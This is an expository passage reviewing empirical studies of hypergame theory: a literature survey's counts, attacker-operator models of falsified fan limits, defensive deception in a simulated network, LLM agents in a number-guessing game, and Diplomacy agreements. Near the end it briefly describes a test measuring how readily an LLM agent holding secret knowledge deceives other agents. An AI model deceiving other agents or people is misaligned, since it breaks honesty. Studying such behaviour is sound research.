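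### How much of the theory people use

For the 2026 version of their survey, Trencsenyi and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "hypergame theory" in April 2026 and found 380 results. After removing duplicates, papers in other languages, earlier surveys and 202 papers that made no real use of hypergames, they had 123. The hypergame was only a tool for an outside analyst in 74 of these papers and could guide an agent's actions in the other 49.

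Of these 49 studies, 36 use the models with levels, 11 use the hypergame normal form and 2 combine them. Players meet repeatedly in 33 studies and choose only once in 16. Cybersecurity is the largest field and accounts for all 11 studies that use the normal form alone. Nearly half of the 49 are theoretical and include no running system.

The survey counts 15 studies as practical, meaning that researchers tested a working system in realistic conditions, and finds that 9 of them simplify the theory. (The survey's classification table labels only 12 studies practical, which would make it nine out of twelve.)

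A simplified hypergame isn't necessarily a first-level one, so this doesn't necessarily support starting at the first level. According to the labels in the same table, seven of the nine choose actions using hypergame expected utility, the planner's formula that includes a fear of being outguessed. Another flattens the hierarchy of beliefs, and the last uses only the idea of a subjective game. People who need a working system evidently prefer a model they can compute, but a count of publications can't show whether a deeper model would have served them better.

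The available software makes that question harder to study. Brumley's HYPANT can't update players' beliefs during play. The Air Force institute's HAT can, but the user has to fill in a normal-form table first. Trencsenyi's logic-based language handles two-player games without memory of earlier rounds. Anyone who wants to compare levels in a repeated conflict will probably have to write their own program.

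### What an operator gains by expecting an attack

Bakker and colleagues come closest to measuring the value of an extra level. In their simplest example, an operator sets a fan's air flow and pressure to use as little power as possible within safe limits. An attacker falsifies the operator's information about those limits. As in the earlier contest over false readings, an operator who corrects for an expected attack adds a third level to the model, and an attacker who allows for the correction adds a fourth.

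| What the attacker does | What the operator expects | Power used | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No attack | 13.97 | |
| Tries to raise power use | No attack | 17.76 | 27% |
| Tries to raise power use, allowing for the correction | An attack on power use | 14.71 | 5% |
| Nothing | An attempt to break the fan | 17.76 | 27% |
| Tries to raise power use | An attempt to break the fan | 22.21 | 59% |

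An operator who expects the right kind of attack does much better than one who expects none, even if the attacker anticipates the correction. But an operator who corrects for an attempt to break the fan when there is no attack wastes as much power as one who suffers a real attack on power use. Guarding against the wrong attack is even worse, because the correction and the falsification push the fan in the same direction. So the extra level helps this operator only if the belief it adds is accurate.

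A false alarm can also be dangerous. If the operator wrongly expects an attack on power use, the fan's power use is only 10.79, but it runs outside its safe limits. A saboteur who deceived an unsuspecting operator would produce almost the same setting. The paper reports a much larger breach for the false alarm (4.92) than for the sabotage (2.20), but its formula gives about 2.2 for both.

Some mistakes have so little effect that modelling who knows about them is hardly worthwhile. When the attacker falsified information about the fan's power consumption instead of its limits, an unsuspecting operator used only 2 per cent more power than with no attack. Allowing for the operator's correction let the attacker raise power use only from 14.26 to 14.30. The losses were small because power use changes slowly around the fan's best setting.

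Bakker and colleagues also prove that in some systems, small errors about the costs don't change the best setting at all. This happens when the limits that apply at that setting are enough to determine it. Systems have no such protection against errors about the limits themselves, since an operator who obeys a false limit will change the setting. An analyst can therefore test how much a mistake changes the decision before collecting evidence about who has noticed it.

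The study has no first-level version, and a first-level attacker couldn't deliberately deceive anyone. It compares its results with the fan under no attack and with an ordinary game in which the attacker really changes the fan's power consumption, raising the operator's cost to 16.68.

The larger example is a room with a fan, a heater and a chiller, which the operator controls over 5, 10 or 20 time steps. Falsifying the outside temperature raises power use by 10 to 12 per cent, and falsifying the room's thermal properties raises it by 2 to 4 per cent. Both attacks are still only second-level, and the operator's problem has only 120 variables even with 20 steps. Each further level adds variables. Bakker and colleagues expect the method to scale best when each player's problem is smooth and convex, which means that if no small change can improve a setting, it is the best one overall.

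### Deception in a simulated network

Defenders can also use deception. In *Foureye*, Wan, Cho and colleagues simulated an attacker working through a network of 500 machines. Each side had eight strategies. Four of the defender's were conventional, including firewalls and software patches, and four were deceptive, including decoy machines and fake encryption keys. They compared defenders with and without the deceptive strategies, both when the players knew each other's moves and when they were uncertain about them.

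The network survived longest in the version of the model where the defender used deception and both players were uncertain. The defender's hypergame expected utility, which it uses to choose its moves, was lowest in that version. This utility reflects the immediate impact and cost of a move, and deception has a high cost, so it does not reliably indicate how long the network will last.

Wan and colleagues say they use first-level hypergames. But their players also hold weighted beliefs about the stage of the attack and fear being wrong about it, and the survey classes the study with the normal form. They didn't run a second-level version, so their results can't show whether one level was enough.

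The simulation also takes for granted how much deception confuses the attacker. The attacker's uncertainty, g, comes from the formula

g = 1 − exp(−λ(1 + (1 − a)d)/T).

T is how long the attacker has watched the network, a is the attacker's chance of detecting a deception, d is 1 if the defender uses deception and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how little the attacker knows at the start. If λ and T are both 1 and the attacker can't detect deception, using it raises g, the attacker's confusion, from 0.63 to 0.86. The program can then calculate how this confusion affects the network. Finding out whether real attackers become this confused would require studying them.

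Part of the benefit also comes from learning about intruders rather than confusing them. A defender who uses deception lets low-risk intruders stay and learns from them, which improves the detection of later intrusions. Without deception, the defender evicts them at once. Wan and colleagues also chose two settings to maximise the network's survival in the version with deception and uncertainty, but they report that changing these settings had little effect.

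The four versions differ in what the defender can do and in what the players know. They show how a network fares in different circumstances, but not which model the defender should use in each. To compare models, a researcher could keep the attacker fixed and let the defender plan with an ordinary game, a first-level hypergame and then a second-level one. Wan and colleagues have published their code, so somebody could try this without rebuilding the network.

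More recent work lets the defender learn. *Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines hypergames with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. It argues that earlier hypergame defences mostly suited networks that hardly move and where energy and bandwidth are not scarce, and that learning can produce better solutions. With learning, an analyst might not have to specify every belief in advance. But a program trained in a simulator adapts to the simulated attackers, so its choices can still depend on its programmers' assumptions about what attackers get wrong.

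### Language models in a guessing game

Language models can explain in words what they expect an opponent to think. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis used this ability to build hypergames automatically in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025). Their agents play a game in which two players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closer to two-thirds of the average wins. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so a player who chooses 0 can't lose.

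The agent works in steps:

1. It reads a description of the game and explains what the opponent will probably choose.
2. The program counts the nested viewpoints in this explanation, such as what the agent thinks the opponent thinks.
3. It records a subjective game with that many viewpoints.
4. The agent chooses its own number in response to the expected guess.

Trencsenyi and colleagues compared the agents with 132 students and 130 professionals who had played the same game in an earlier experiment. They also converted each average guess into a number of level-k reasoning steps, counting a guess of 50 as zero steps, 33.3 as one and 22.2 as two.

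| Player | Average guess | Steps implied by the guess | Viewpoints in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.57 | 0.84 | |
| Professionals | 27.73 | 1.45 | |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 1.28 | 2.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 | 1.92 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3 | 2.92 | 2.57 |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 3.69 | 2.27 |

Haiku was the closest to the human average. The other models chose lower numbers, but none of them chose 0, while about a tenth of the students and more than a third of the professionals did. A player here needs to notice that the lower number wins, rather than do deeper level-k reasoning. Someone who reasons four steps ahead guesses about 10 and still loses to a person who has noticed this.

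The explanations are also an unreliable measure of reasoning depth. Haiku and Sonnet described the same number of viewpoints on average but made quite different guesses, and GPT-4o's guesses implied more steps than its explanations contained. An analyst who read only the explanations would have put the wrong number of levels into a hypergame model.

In a follow-up, *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) tested whether more elaborate agents play more like people. They collected more than 2,000 answers from 25 versions of their agents, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a standard economic learning model. Some agents chose a number directly, while others predicted the opponent's guess before choosing. This version of the framework left out the explicit evaluation of nested beliefs, so the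 study tests the added prediction step rather than a deeper hypergame.

Having agents predict before choosing had no significant effect on how closely the population as a whole matched the average depth of human reasoning. It could also change behaviour in unwanted ways. With one set of instructions, 8 of 100 Sonnet agents that predicted first picked 0, compared with 52 of 100 that chose directly and a human figure of 23. When agents had to play specifically as students or experts, predicting first did bring their reasoning depth closer to that of the group they were imitating. In the plainest version, it also used nearly three times as much text.

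Both studies used models that are several generations old by the end of 2026, so the models' failure to find 0 is weak evidence about what current models can do. The larger problem with the experiment, which a newer model wouldn't fix, is that both players receive the same rules and neither has a reason to think the other sees a different game. The studies test how far players reason about each other, which is the subject of level-k models, and leave out the misperception that hypergames are meant to represent.

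Newer tests give players different information. In the game used by *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows something the others don't and learns from its instructions that this knowledge is secret. This resembles a second-level hypergame with one informed player. But the test measures how readily the agent deceives the others, and its results come from one game with two versions of the instructions. To learn whether modelling the others' ignorance is useful, a researcher would also need to test an agent that has the same knowledge but doesn't know it is secret.

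### Evidence from people

The best human evidence in this group comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and may break their promises. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, by Abhishek Kulkarni and co-authors, uses second-level hypergames to predict which agreements players will keep. Second-level hypergames suit Diplomacy because each player must guess how a partner sees the situation without knowing what the partner has promised others.

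The study covers 140 online games between people. GPT-4o picks out the places that two players mention in their messages, and smaller models trained on Diplomacy estimate whether the conversation has changed what the players are likely to do. For each agreement found, the program multiplies its value to each player by that player's estimate of the chance that the partner will keep it, then multiplies the two results together.

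The researchers then ranked each agreement against alternatives involving the same pieces. A useful score should rank honoured agreements near the top and broken ones lower. The measure of success equals 1 if the real agreement always ranks first.

| Method | Agreements people kept | Agreements people broke |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated equilibrium value alone | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Hypergame score, counting only first places | 0.74 | 0.26 |

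The equilibrium values hardly differ between the two groups, while the hypergame score separates them clearly. But unlike the equilibrium values, the hypergame score also uses the players' messages to estimate whether a partner will cooperate. The improvement could therefore come from the messages, from modelling the partner's point of view, or from both. A first-level model with access to the messages would help distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

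The labels are imperfect too. When tested against agreements that the researchers had marked by hand, the program found 48 per cent of them, and 63 per cent of those it reported were real. It also uses the same specialised models to find agreements and to score them, which could inflate the results. The hand-marked games help to check both problems, and the difference was even larger in those games. For agreements that people kept, the hypergame score reached 0.94, compared with 0.28 for the equilibrium values.

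These players made real choices, but nobody controlled what they knew about one another. The experimenters in the guessing game did, but they gave everyone the same game. None of these studies is a controlled experiment in which people see different games without knowing it, so none directly tests the difference between a first-level and a second-level hypergame.

The two firms' game could provide such a test. Everyone playing A would see all three rows, while those playing B would see only Shops and Online. Half of the A players would be told that B's table is shorter and that B doesn't know this. The first-level model predicts that uninformed A players will buy the supplier 2/7 of the time, and the second-level model predicts that informed ones will always buy it. People seldom randomise in exact equilibrium proportions, so the difference between the two groups would be more informative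 than how closely the uninformed players match 2/7.

The experimenter would also need some B players who see the full table, to separate the effect of the missing row from the effect of the limited foresight that level-k models describe.
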